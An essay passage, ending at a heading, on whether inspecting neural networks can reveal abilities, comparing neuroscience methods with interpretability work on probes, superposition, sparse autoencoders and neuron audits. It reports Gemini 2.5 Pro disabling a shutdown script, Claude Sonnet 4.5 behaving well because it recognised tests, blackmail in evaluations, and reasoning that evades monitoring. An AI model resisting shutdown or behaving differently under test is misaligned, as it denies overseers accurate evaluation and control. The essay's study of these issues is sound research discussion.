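If a probe works better on a trained network than on random copies of it, the network has learned something in training, but it may not use what the probe finds. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they began training classifiers on patterns of activity across many voxels, for example to identify what sort of object a person was looking at. Ritchie and colleagues (2019), among others, warned that scientists may be able to decode something from a brain region that plays no part in producing behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example a vision experiment in which researchers could decode a picture's category from activity patterns in much of the visual system, but only some of those patterns predicted how people would categorise it.

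Recordings of a unit can be identical in two networks even when only one of them can do the task. In the nine-number network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, unit h₂ is active only when both inputs are 1, and the output unit multiplies it by −2. Changing that weight to 0 does not affect h₂, so a probe on h₂ would still detect with perfect accuracy whether both inputs are 1. But the output is now just h₁, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible inputs, so the network can no longer do its task. Anyone who has the weights can see which one changed.

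In a large model, a piece of information affects the output through too many weights to trace by eye. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models encoded grammatical properties that their task didn't require, and in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour. A probe can detect knowledge of chemistry, which is one ingredient of an ability, without showing whether any prompt gets the model to use that knowledge.

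The usual remedy is to remove or change the information and see whether the output changes. Hu and colleagues count this as one step of several. They start from the rule that every conclusion depends on how the researchers measured, and add five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study (a neuron, a feature, a circuit) as a hypothesis that may be wrong.
2. Separate information that a network represents from information that it uses.
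3. Separate the finding that a part matters from an account of what it does.
4. Work out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same in other conditions and other networks, and then reconsider the first choice.

Even an exact intervention can mislead researchers about how much an ability depends on one part of a brain or network. When researchers briefly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the song breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the bird loses its song for a while and then recovers it. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits further along, which makes the region look more essential than it is. Language models can also compensate, and they do so without a recovery period. When researchers switch off attention heads, which carry information between tokens, later parts of the model make up for some of the loss, by an amount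 that varies with the input.

A toy example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how such compensation can hide a mechanism. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1, and two units, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit leaves the output unchanged, because the other still carries the signal. Someone who ablates one unit at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. A search for the smallest part that reproduces the behaviour would find two equally good answers, A alone and B alone. However, setting either unit to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which shows that both units feed the output.

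Mice that are waiting to make a planned movement show preparatory activity on both sides of a motor-planning area of the brain. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, the activity there quickly came back, but when they silenced both sides, it had not come back by the end of the wait. Each side could evidently maintain the plan alone and restore it in the other.

Experimenters can disable any combination of a network's parts, on the same input, as often as they like, but they have to know which combinations to try. Forty components that can each be on or off already allow about a trillion combinations, and in a large model a backup route may exist only for some inputs. Exact interventions therefore weaken the lesson from neuroscience without removing it. If disabling a part impairs a task, that shows the part is involved, but a part may be involved even when disabling it has no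 effect.

### Predicting how well someone will do

Knowing which process is under way doesn't tell us how good someone is at it. A scan for abilities would need to predict performance, and brain imaging has a poor record of doing so. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total to look for links between differences in people's brains, such as the thickness of the cortex or how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together, and differences in mental health or cognitive test scores.

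The links were tiny. In the main dataset, of children aged 9 and 10, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1 per cent exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in a second sample was 0.16. Someone using that brain measure to guess which of two people scores higher would be right about 55 per cent of the time.

Smaller studies had reported much stronger links, mostly because of chance. A typical imaging study has about 25 participants, which gives a correlation a 99 per cent margin of error of plus or minus 0.52. Two studies of that size can reach opposite conclusions about the same link. With fewer than 500 people, about 5 per cent of significant findings replicated in a second sample of the same size, and with nearly 2,000 people, 25 per cent did. Cortical thickness and the cognitive tests both give nearly the same result when researchers repeat them on the same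 person, so noisy measurement is not the main reason findings failed to replicate.

*Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* describes one such failure to repeat earlier findings that tied personality to patterns of brain connectivity. It concludes that the link may exist, but that the statistics of whole-brain searches make it hard to establish.

Marek and colleagues did get more robust results from models that combine many brain measures than from single measures, and from cognitive tests than from mental health questionnaires. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that studies using combined measures don't always need thousands of people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, argue that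 better study design also helps. But even a finding that replicates can be too weak for us to infer much about any one person.

How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of study. The nearest equivalent would be to compute some internal measure for each model in a collection and correlate it with the models' test scores. With 25 models, the margin of error would be about as wide as with 25 people, even if the recordings were perfect, because it depends on the number of cases. Most interpretability research instead intervenes on a single model. This is closer to studying the effects of brain injuries, and Marek and colleagues point out that injuries, interventions and repeated measurements of the same person all show larger effects. The weak correlations between people's brains and their test scores are therefore a poor argument against examining a single network.

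One argument that scans do not show what a mind can do is that analysts disagree about what the scans show. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues showed in 2020 that research groups given the same brain data and the same question reached different results. Some of that disagreement may come from the way neuroscientists draw their maps. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains that most maps show only the voxels above a threshold and leave the rest blank, so a slight difference in strength can look like the difference between activity and none. A reanalysis that kept the weaker results visible found more agreement among the groups than people had thought.

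Analyses of neural networks can also disagree, even when the data are complete and free of noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites circuits that change with minor experimental choices, and exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. As with the brain maps, agreement may be better at a coarser level. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers train several sparse autoencoders separately, the individual features can differ while the larger subspaces they occupy stay much the same. Because reasonable analyses can disagree, anyone who infers what a model can do from its internals should check whether another analysis gives the same answer.

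An older argument comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that someone who wants to understand how birds fly should start with aerodynamics, not feathers. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should likewise establish what a system does before asking which parts do it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) adds that people understand a language model's hardware and matrix multiplications very well, and chose its training objective themselves, yet keep failing to predict its abilities from the objective, the data and the architecture.

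Most successes so far have depended on researchers knowing which ability to look for. Poldrack's database could link a region to language only because the experiments in it had given people language tasks. Nanda and colleagues had trained their network on modular addition alone, so they knew in advance what they were trying to explain. Nobody has a comparable description of what a general-purpose language model does.

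## The case for testing models instead of inspecting them

Most of what anyone knows about a general-purpose model comes from giving it tasks. CeSIA's *Evaluation Techniques*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, separates behavioural techniques, which examine what a model does, from internal techniques, which examine how it does it. People who favour testing think that knowledge of abilities has to come from behaviour and that internal evidence can at most supplement it, though they disagree quite a lot about how much it can add.

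Neuroscientists have had a version of this argument. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer and colleagues (2017) complain that new tools for recording and controlling neurons have drawn attention away from the careful study of animal and human behaviour. In their view, researchers gain understanding from behavioural experiments, then intervene on neurons to test which parts of the brain are responsible for the behaviour. Without the behavioural work, someone who finds a circuit doesn't know what it is supposed to explain.

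One of their examples is the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. Patients might be slow because they can't move fast without losing accuracy, or because something makes them reluctant to put in the effort. Knowing which brain cells the disease destroys doesn't show which explanation is right. Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer found out in 2007 by asking patients to reach for targets at set speeds. At the same speed, patients were as accurate as healthy people, but they needed more attempts to make the required number of sufficiently fast movements. They were still able to move fast accurately, but were less inclined to do so.

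A language model might recall known chemical reactions but fail to plan new ones. Someone looking for its "chemistry circuit" would have to test it with well-chosen chemistry questions to find out which of these skills the circuit has to account for.

### Too large to explain

A few weeks after Amodei published his hopes for a "brain scan", Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They see large models as complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone will understand a model by working up from its neurons.

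The main argument for testing is that a leading model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, or under a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly argued in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved that problem ages ago. A summary can still describe the main patterns, but it leaves out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones.

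This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a much weaker one against explaining a single ability. The circle method for modular addition can be explained in a few lines of trigonometry, although the network that uses it has 512 neurons and many more weights. An explanation too long for anyone to remember could also be useful if software can search it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to weak results from past attempts to inspect models. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a network's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded most strongly to another kind when researchers tried a different collection of text. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of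 Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, involved in a single task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The essay goes too far in calling the returns "roughly nonexistent". These cases show that several tools misled their users, but the essay doesn't discuss Anthropic's tracing of a model's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, which had appeared two months earlier and had held up in a test on the real model.

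Hendrycks and Hiscott still support looking inside models, but they favour representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons rather than individual parts. They argue that the organisation of the network should matter more than any one component, because models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. They also accept the comparison with MRI, since a scan shows which areas of a brain are involved in a task and doesn't trace thoughts neuron by neuron. Their disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about how detailed the scan should be. Researchers would still need tests to establish what the patterns in a less detailed scan mean.

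### Too easy to miss something

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, came to a narrower conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He used to think interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one, because a deceptive model can give its testers the answers they want, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. He now thinks people who reason this way see the flaws of testing clearly but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability.

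The most important difficulty in inspecting a model for abilities is showing that it lacks one. Finding a mechanism for deception is informative, but researchers who find none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model before being confident. A commenter on his post estimated that the best explanations so far cover 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models that they try to explain. Nanda was writing about deception, which is a tendency, but it is just as hard to show by inspection that a model cannot write working malware.

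He also expects models to contain some clean structure and a long tail of odd rules, special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that the important abilities are in the clean part, though he isn't sure. Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic because they expect much of a model's power to come from how it handles the odd cases.

One commenter with experience in neuroscience thought that many interpretability researchers implicitly believe neuroscience would be solved if brains were easier to record and manipulate. The commenter thought the fundamental problems would remain. This is a stronger claim than Nanda's, and rests on one person's judgement of the field.

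Nanda is no more confident in testing. He doubts that any current method will be highly reliable for AI systems far more intelligent than people, so he wants several imperfect checks that fail in different ways. For example, if a behavioural test misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases and an internal check misses 20 per cent, together they miss only 2 per cent, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. The internal check can then be worth having even if it is less reliable than the test. But when a commenter mentioned a deception probe that was 95 to 99 per cent accurate, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes got above 99 per cent on new generations of models in unfamiliar conditions.

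### Interpretability as a supplement

By December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues no longer aimed mainly to reverse-engineer whole networks, as they explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They now choose a safety problem, try the simplest method that might work, and turn to more complicated tools only if it fails. They check their progress with "proxy tasks", measurable problems on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

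One research team came to want practical tests after working with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools and judged them largely by how closely they could reproduce a model's activations. Nobody could say how a given reconstruction error affected an autoencoder's usefulness. The researchers learned more by trying the autoencoders on specific tasks. They had predicted, for instance, that a classifier built from a few of the features an autoencoder had found would handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

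Sometimes the simplest way to understand a model's behaviour is to test it without looking inside. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was warned that it would be shut down before it finished solving maths problems on a computer. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to let the shutdown happen. This looked like self-preservation, but after reading the model's written reasoning, researchers suspected that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time.

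The team's leading example of useful interpretability is a case where testing had failed. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behaviour 0 per cent of the time, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. Internal access made the test more informative, but the researchers still learned the rate by observing what the model did.

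Some interpretability researchers dislike this approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that interpretability methods take more resources than behavioural ones, yet have to beat them on the behavioural methods' own measures. Work then survives if it scores well, whether or not it has helped anyone understand the model. This is a fair worry about basic research, which may take a long time to produce useful results. It matters less for someone who wants to know what a model can do, because they need correct answers, whichever method supplies them.

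Nanda's view had changed little by October 2026. That month Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who had helped find the car detector in InceptionV1, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

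Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction in a similar way, but partly because it trusts behavioural methods less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, and now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. DeepMind's investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked because the model's confusion appeared in its written reasoning. If such confusion stops appearing there, reading the reasoning, which is the simplest method, will often fail, and inspecting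 models' internals will become more useful even if it is no more reliable than before.

### What a pass and a failure show

However carefully a test is scored, a failure may only mean that the testers didn't bring out an ability the model has, though a genuine pass does show that the model has it.

Researchers put a lot of effort into elicitation for this reason. The easiest method is a better prompt, perhaps with worked examples. Testers can also give the model tools, more time to reason or many attempts, or place it in a program that checks its work and has it try again. Further training on similar tasks is usually the most powerful method, but it changes the weights, so testers have to decide whether they brought out an ability or taught a new one. If training on a few dozen examples improves performance a lot, the model probably had most of the ability already.

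These choices can change scores substantially. Tools alone raised Kimi K3's score on very hard exam questions by 12.5 percentage points. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an AI agent's performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting point, using only the equivalent of eight hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Their methods included repeated attempts, revised prompts and training on the agent's own successful runs. A developer who had tested only the original agent would have underestimated what an attacker with a small budget could achieve with it.

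How much a failed test shows depends on how good the testers' methods are at eliciting the ability. Suppose testers think a model has a 50 per cent chance of having some ability, and their methods would bring it out in 60 per cent of the models that have it. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops only to 29 per cent. With a 95 per cent success rate, it drops to 5 per cent. Nobody knows this rate for a new model and a new ability, and the rate for last year's model may not apply.

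Testing can also miss rare successes. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 100 attempts in a row about 90 per cent of the time, so testers may reasonably conclude that it can't do the task. But someone who can run it 10,000 times and check the answers automatically will almost certainly get a correct one.

The case for testing assumes that a model treats a test as it would treat the same task anywhere else, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In a test of ability, the main risk is that the model does worse than it could. It can't solve a problem that is beyond it, so a genuine pass is still evidence of ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing. In a test of tendencies, good behaviour is the less reliable result, because a model that would misbehave elsewhere can easily behave well during the test. Running more tests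 helps little if the model recognises those too.

### A prediction made before the test

Anyone who wants to improve on testing by looking inside a model should be able to predict a test's results before anyone runs it. Explaining the results afterwards is much easier, because an investigator who knows that a model is good at chemistry can usually find some feature that seems related to chemistry.

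*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes testing understanding with falsifiable predictions. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. The predictions should also be about something other than features and circuits. The team regards a feature that activates on examples that look like awareness of being tested as weaker evidence than a direction that, when added to the activations, changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

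A prediction about abilities also has to beat simple guesses. If earlier models of about the same size passed 16 of 20 tasks, someone who has never seen the weights can predict the same 16 passes and will often be nearly right. An inspector who gets 16 right has added nothing to that guess. Even the study of modular addition falls short of this standard, because the researchers chose their internal measures after the network had finished training. They would have made a real forecast if they had watched a new network train and predicted when its accuracy would rise.

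Inspection could help most where tests have failed to reveal an ability. The inspector would have to name the missed ability and say what kind of prompt or training should bring it out, and the model would then have to show it when prompted or trained that way.

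## Why raw weights are hard to read

Finding a missed ability by looking inside a model requires understanding its weights. Lillicrap and Kording point out that a programmer can define a network that recognises objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but after training its knowledge is in millions of weights, which are far harder to understand than the code. They suspect that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists might get further by studying how brains develop and learn. That advice doesn't help much with a finished model, because the same code trained on different text produces a model with different abilities, and the difference is in the weights.

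Raw weights are hard to read mainly because it is hard to work out what any of the numbers stand for. Their quantity is a smaller problem, since software can search trillions of numbers.

### A single weight means nothing on its own

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with all the weights into and out of them, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 32 units has 32 × 31 × … × 1 possible orders, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, and all of them give the same output for any given input. Olah's car detector is unit 447 in one particular trained copy of InceptionV1, but retraining the network from a different random start could put a car detector anywhere in the layer.

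The size of a weight is arbitrary too, at least in networks that use relu. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and its bias doubles its activation, because relu(2z) = 2·relu(z). If its outgoing weights are then halved, nothing further along changes. The nine-number network that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 could equally well be:

y = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 1·relu(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

The last weight is now −1 instead of −2, but the outputs are the same. With the original incoming weights, a −1 in that position made the network compute "at least one of the two". So the same −1 can be part of either computation, depending on the earlier weights.

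Many current language models, including Alibaba's Qwen models, use a more complicated neuron in which even the signs of some weights are arbitrary. The neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes the first through a smooth relative of relu, and multiplies the result by the second. The product is the neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative (researchers call the two signs the neuron's "poles"). The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, called its output vector, and adds the result to a running total that all the layers share. Flipping the signs of both the output vector and the weights in the second sum leaves the model's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel.

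As a result, nobody can learn anything from a single weight or compare two models number by number. This isn't a serious obstacle for someone who studies whole units, because they can ignore the units' order and put them all on a common scale.

### Which weights matter depends on the input

When the total in a ReLU unit is negative, its activation is 0 and its outgoing weights have no effect on the network's output for that input. For any fixed set of active units, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, which is easy to read, but the set changes with the input. A layer of 32 units has 2³² possible on/off patterns, about 4.3 billion. If the layer receives only two numbers, at most 529 of these patterns can occur, but with 32 or more inputs, all of them can.

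Language models seem to rely on a fairly small share of their neurons for any one token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. For each token, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks of each layer and set the others to zero. The model's loss rose by just 2.9 per cent. Someone explaining how the model processes a single token may therefore be able to ignore more than nine-tenths of those neurons. They can't delete the ignored neurons permanently, because the next token may need a different set.

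Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but the number they need is still larger, so there is more to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold.

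Attention makes the weights' effects depend on the input in another way. An attention head gives each token it can draw on a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token j = e^(score of j) / (e^(score of 1) + … + e^(score of n))

The weights fix how an attention head computes its scores, but those scores are then normalized by a total that depends on every other token in the text. A head may therefore attend strongly to a word in one sentence and hardly at all in another because the other words are different.

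*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a way around this for some heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. For these heads, the denominator stays roughly constant as long as the kind of text doesn't change. The researchers measured it on one sample text and then treated it as fixed, which turned the heads' combined output into a weighted sum over the surrounding words. They could then use the weights alone to find hundreds of neurons that respond to general properties of the surrounding text, including some that had not been active on the sample.

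This example shows that weights can reveal what part of a network would do on text nobody had run through it. The first layer is the easiest place to do this, though, because it works directly on the tokens, while every later layer works on the output of earlier layers.

### More features than neurons

Early studies suggested that most neurons don't do a single job that a person could name. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gave polysemanticity as the reason for looking beyond individual neurons.

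The leading explanation was superposition. A network that needs more features than it has neurons can store them as overlapping directions among its activations. The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons, with the features' directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each active feature adds its direction to the two activations. A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

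| Active features | Activations | Readouts for features 1, 2, 3 | After relu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the others pick up negative interference, which ReLU removes. When two are active at strength 1, each reads out at half its true strength. No better readout could fix this in general, because the two activations would be the same if features 1 and 2 each had strength 1.5 and feature 3 had strength 0.5. When all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as when no feature is active.

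The arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about one in a hundred of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, they coincide in four out of seven such cases, and the network would perform better if it dropped one of the features.

Real networks have much more room than this. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with a half in the example, so a network can fit many more features than it has dimensions. But the interference still adds up, and with 100 other features active, a typical readout would be off by around 0.16.

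Neither neuron in the example stands for a single feature. The first goes up with feature 1 and down with features 2 and 3, while the second does not respond to feature 1. A reader cannot tell from the two neurons that there are three features rather than four, or where their directions lie. Turning all three directions by the same angle would not change the readouts, so a network would work equally well with any of these arrangements.

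### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the usual attempt to recover the hidden features. The autoencoder takes a list of activations x and assigns a strength f to each of m candidate features, with most of the strengths at zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

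‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, so the first term measures the error. The second term penalizes using many features, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. The learned list of directions is called the dictionary. With the right three directions, the autoencoder would represent the activations (1, 0) as feature 1 alone.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary. The model in Anthropic's 2023 study had 512 neurons, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that the researchers tried dictionaries of roughly 2,000 to 100,000 features for it. Treating any of these figures as the number of concepts the model has would be a mistake.

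The penalty can also produce features that the network doesn't use. When features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The true description uses two features of strength 1, so its penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with an extra direction along (0.5, 0.87) could describe the same activations with one feature of strength 1, which reduces the penalty to λ. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, training will favour the extra direction. A model that represents "red" and "triangle" separately might then appear to have a single feature for red triangles.

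The same penalty makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature whose true strength is 1, the best value of f is 1 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.2 gives 0.9. Some newer designs limit the number of active features instead, which removes the shrinkage but still rewards combined features. Separately trained autoencoders can also produce different features, and these tools often fail control tests on random networks.

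Researchers can also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how well it still works. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually makes a language model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit takes autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq thinks many people miss how large the damage is because papers report the rise in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements take more computing power as the loss gets lower.

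Nanda agreed with the basic point but replied that converting loss into computing power is hard to do properly and that autoencoders could be useful anyway. They can help someone form a hypothesis, but using them to list a network's abilities is riskier, because a skill may depend on the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

### Splitting up the weights

Since 2025 some researchers, including Bushnaq, have tried to decompose the weights themselves. Their method, parameter decomposition, expresses a table of weights as the sum of many tables of the same shape, called components. Any table can be split in endless ways, so they use training to find a split in which each component is simple and any one input needs only a few of them. An input doesn't need a component if removing that component leaves the output the same.

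In the example with three features, the weights that store the features form a table of six numbers. That table is the sum of three others, each holding the two numbers for one feature and zeros everywhere else. If only feature 1 is active, deleting the other two tables would not change the activations. The split is easy here because the features are known, but in a language model the method has to find it without knowing them.

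The method is appealing because its components add up to the actual network, whereas an autoencoder leaves some of the activations unexplained. But researchers judge which components matter by running the model on particular inputs, so they can miss a component that matters only for a rare request. The first version of the method also needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, and researchers tried it mainly on toy networks.

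A later version from Goodfire, called VPD, has produced some indirect evidence against superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) notes that VPD found fewer working components in a model's layers of neurons than there were neurons. If the layers performed many more computations than they had neurons, we would expect VPD to find more components than neurons. But the count would also be low if VPD merged separate computations or missed rare ones.

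Linsefors suspects that superposition occurs mostly in the residual stream, the running total that the layers share, and not in the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise and the residual stream needs compression much more. In Qwen3-32B, for example, about 1.6 million neurons write into a stream of 5,120 numbers, which is 320 neurons for every number. If Linsefors is right, someone who wants to read a model should start with its neurons, as the field first did.

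### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata reached a similar view of neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which drew much more attention. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in this work.

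Cammarata helped assemble the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. He now says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's article on the essay. If so, the neuron should, for example, respond to a plain V, and respond less strongly to a cat if something hides the shape. These predictions don't follow from the description "cats and cars".

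Another famous example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought the feature was stored there and that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since introduced for other reasons. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the retrained version. He concludes that the original was hard to interpret because its design kept the deep layers from training well, and that poor tools made the problem look worse.

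His most direct test of superposition trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of room, the smallest versions should have had the strangest combinations. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is good evidence about one family of image networks, but it may not apply to language models, which have to store far more facts, and rarer ones.

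Cammarata attributes most of the apparent jumble in language models to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then extends to things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic, but each new use grew out of an earlier one.

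Cammarata bases his main estimates on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's two poles separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related ones. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. If those shares hold for the whole model, that last group contains roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

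Earlier scores were much lower. In 2023 an OpenAI project that he had started rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's study of the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The models, the tools and the standard for counting something as one job have all changed since then, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from each.

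Cammarata acknowledges that the score depends heavily on such choices. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it looks more specific if the auditor ignores weak activations. When he counts only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were fairly small. The Titanic neuron also seemed to respond to some unrelated things, until he noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The auditing tool had missed this because it used only earlier text.

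He reasonably treats that as a warning about imperfect tools. But a person who looks for long enough can find something in common between almost any two things, so auditors who keep searching until a neuron makes sense will tend to report that neurons make sense, whether or not they do.

### What his critics dispute

*Media Monitor* reports that MIT Technology Review's article includes several objections. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis, so the two may largely agree on its status. Potts's second point is more serious, because if a model's behaviour depends on how thousands of neurons combine, naming the neurons leaves most of that behaviour unexplained. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations matter, and says some readers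 have taken his claims too far.

*Media Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, thinks the essay leaves the public too optimistic about the field. Hilton estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. His figure measures something different from Cammarata's 90 per cent, because Cammarata counts neurons whose job someone can name, while Hilton is talking about how much of the model's working anyone can explain. Hilton's organisation judges explanations by a demanding standard, whether they let someone estimate what a network will do without running it. Neither percentage is based on an agreed unit of understanding, and Hilton's is best read as "almost nothing".

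Nanda's lukewarm reply is consistent with his doubts about using inspection to rule anything out. To show that a model lacks an ability, an inspector would also have to account for the remaining few per cent of poles, the weak activations and the combinations.

### From labels to predictions

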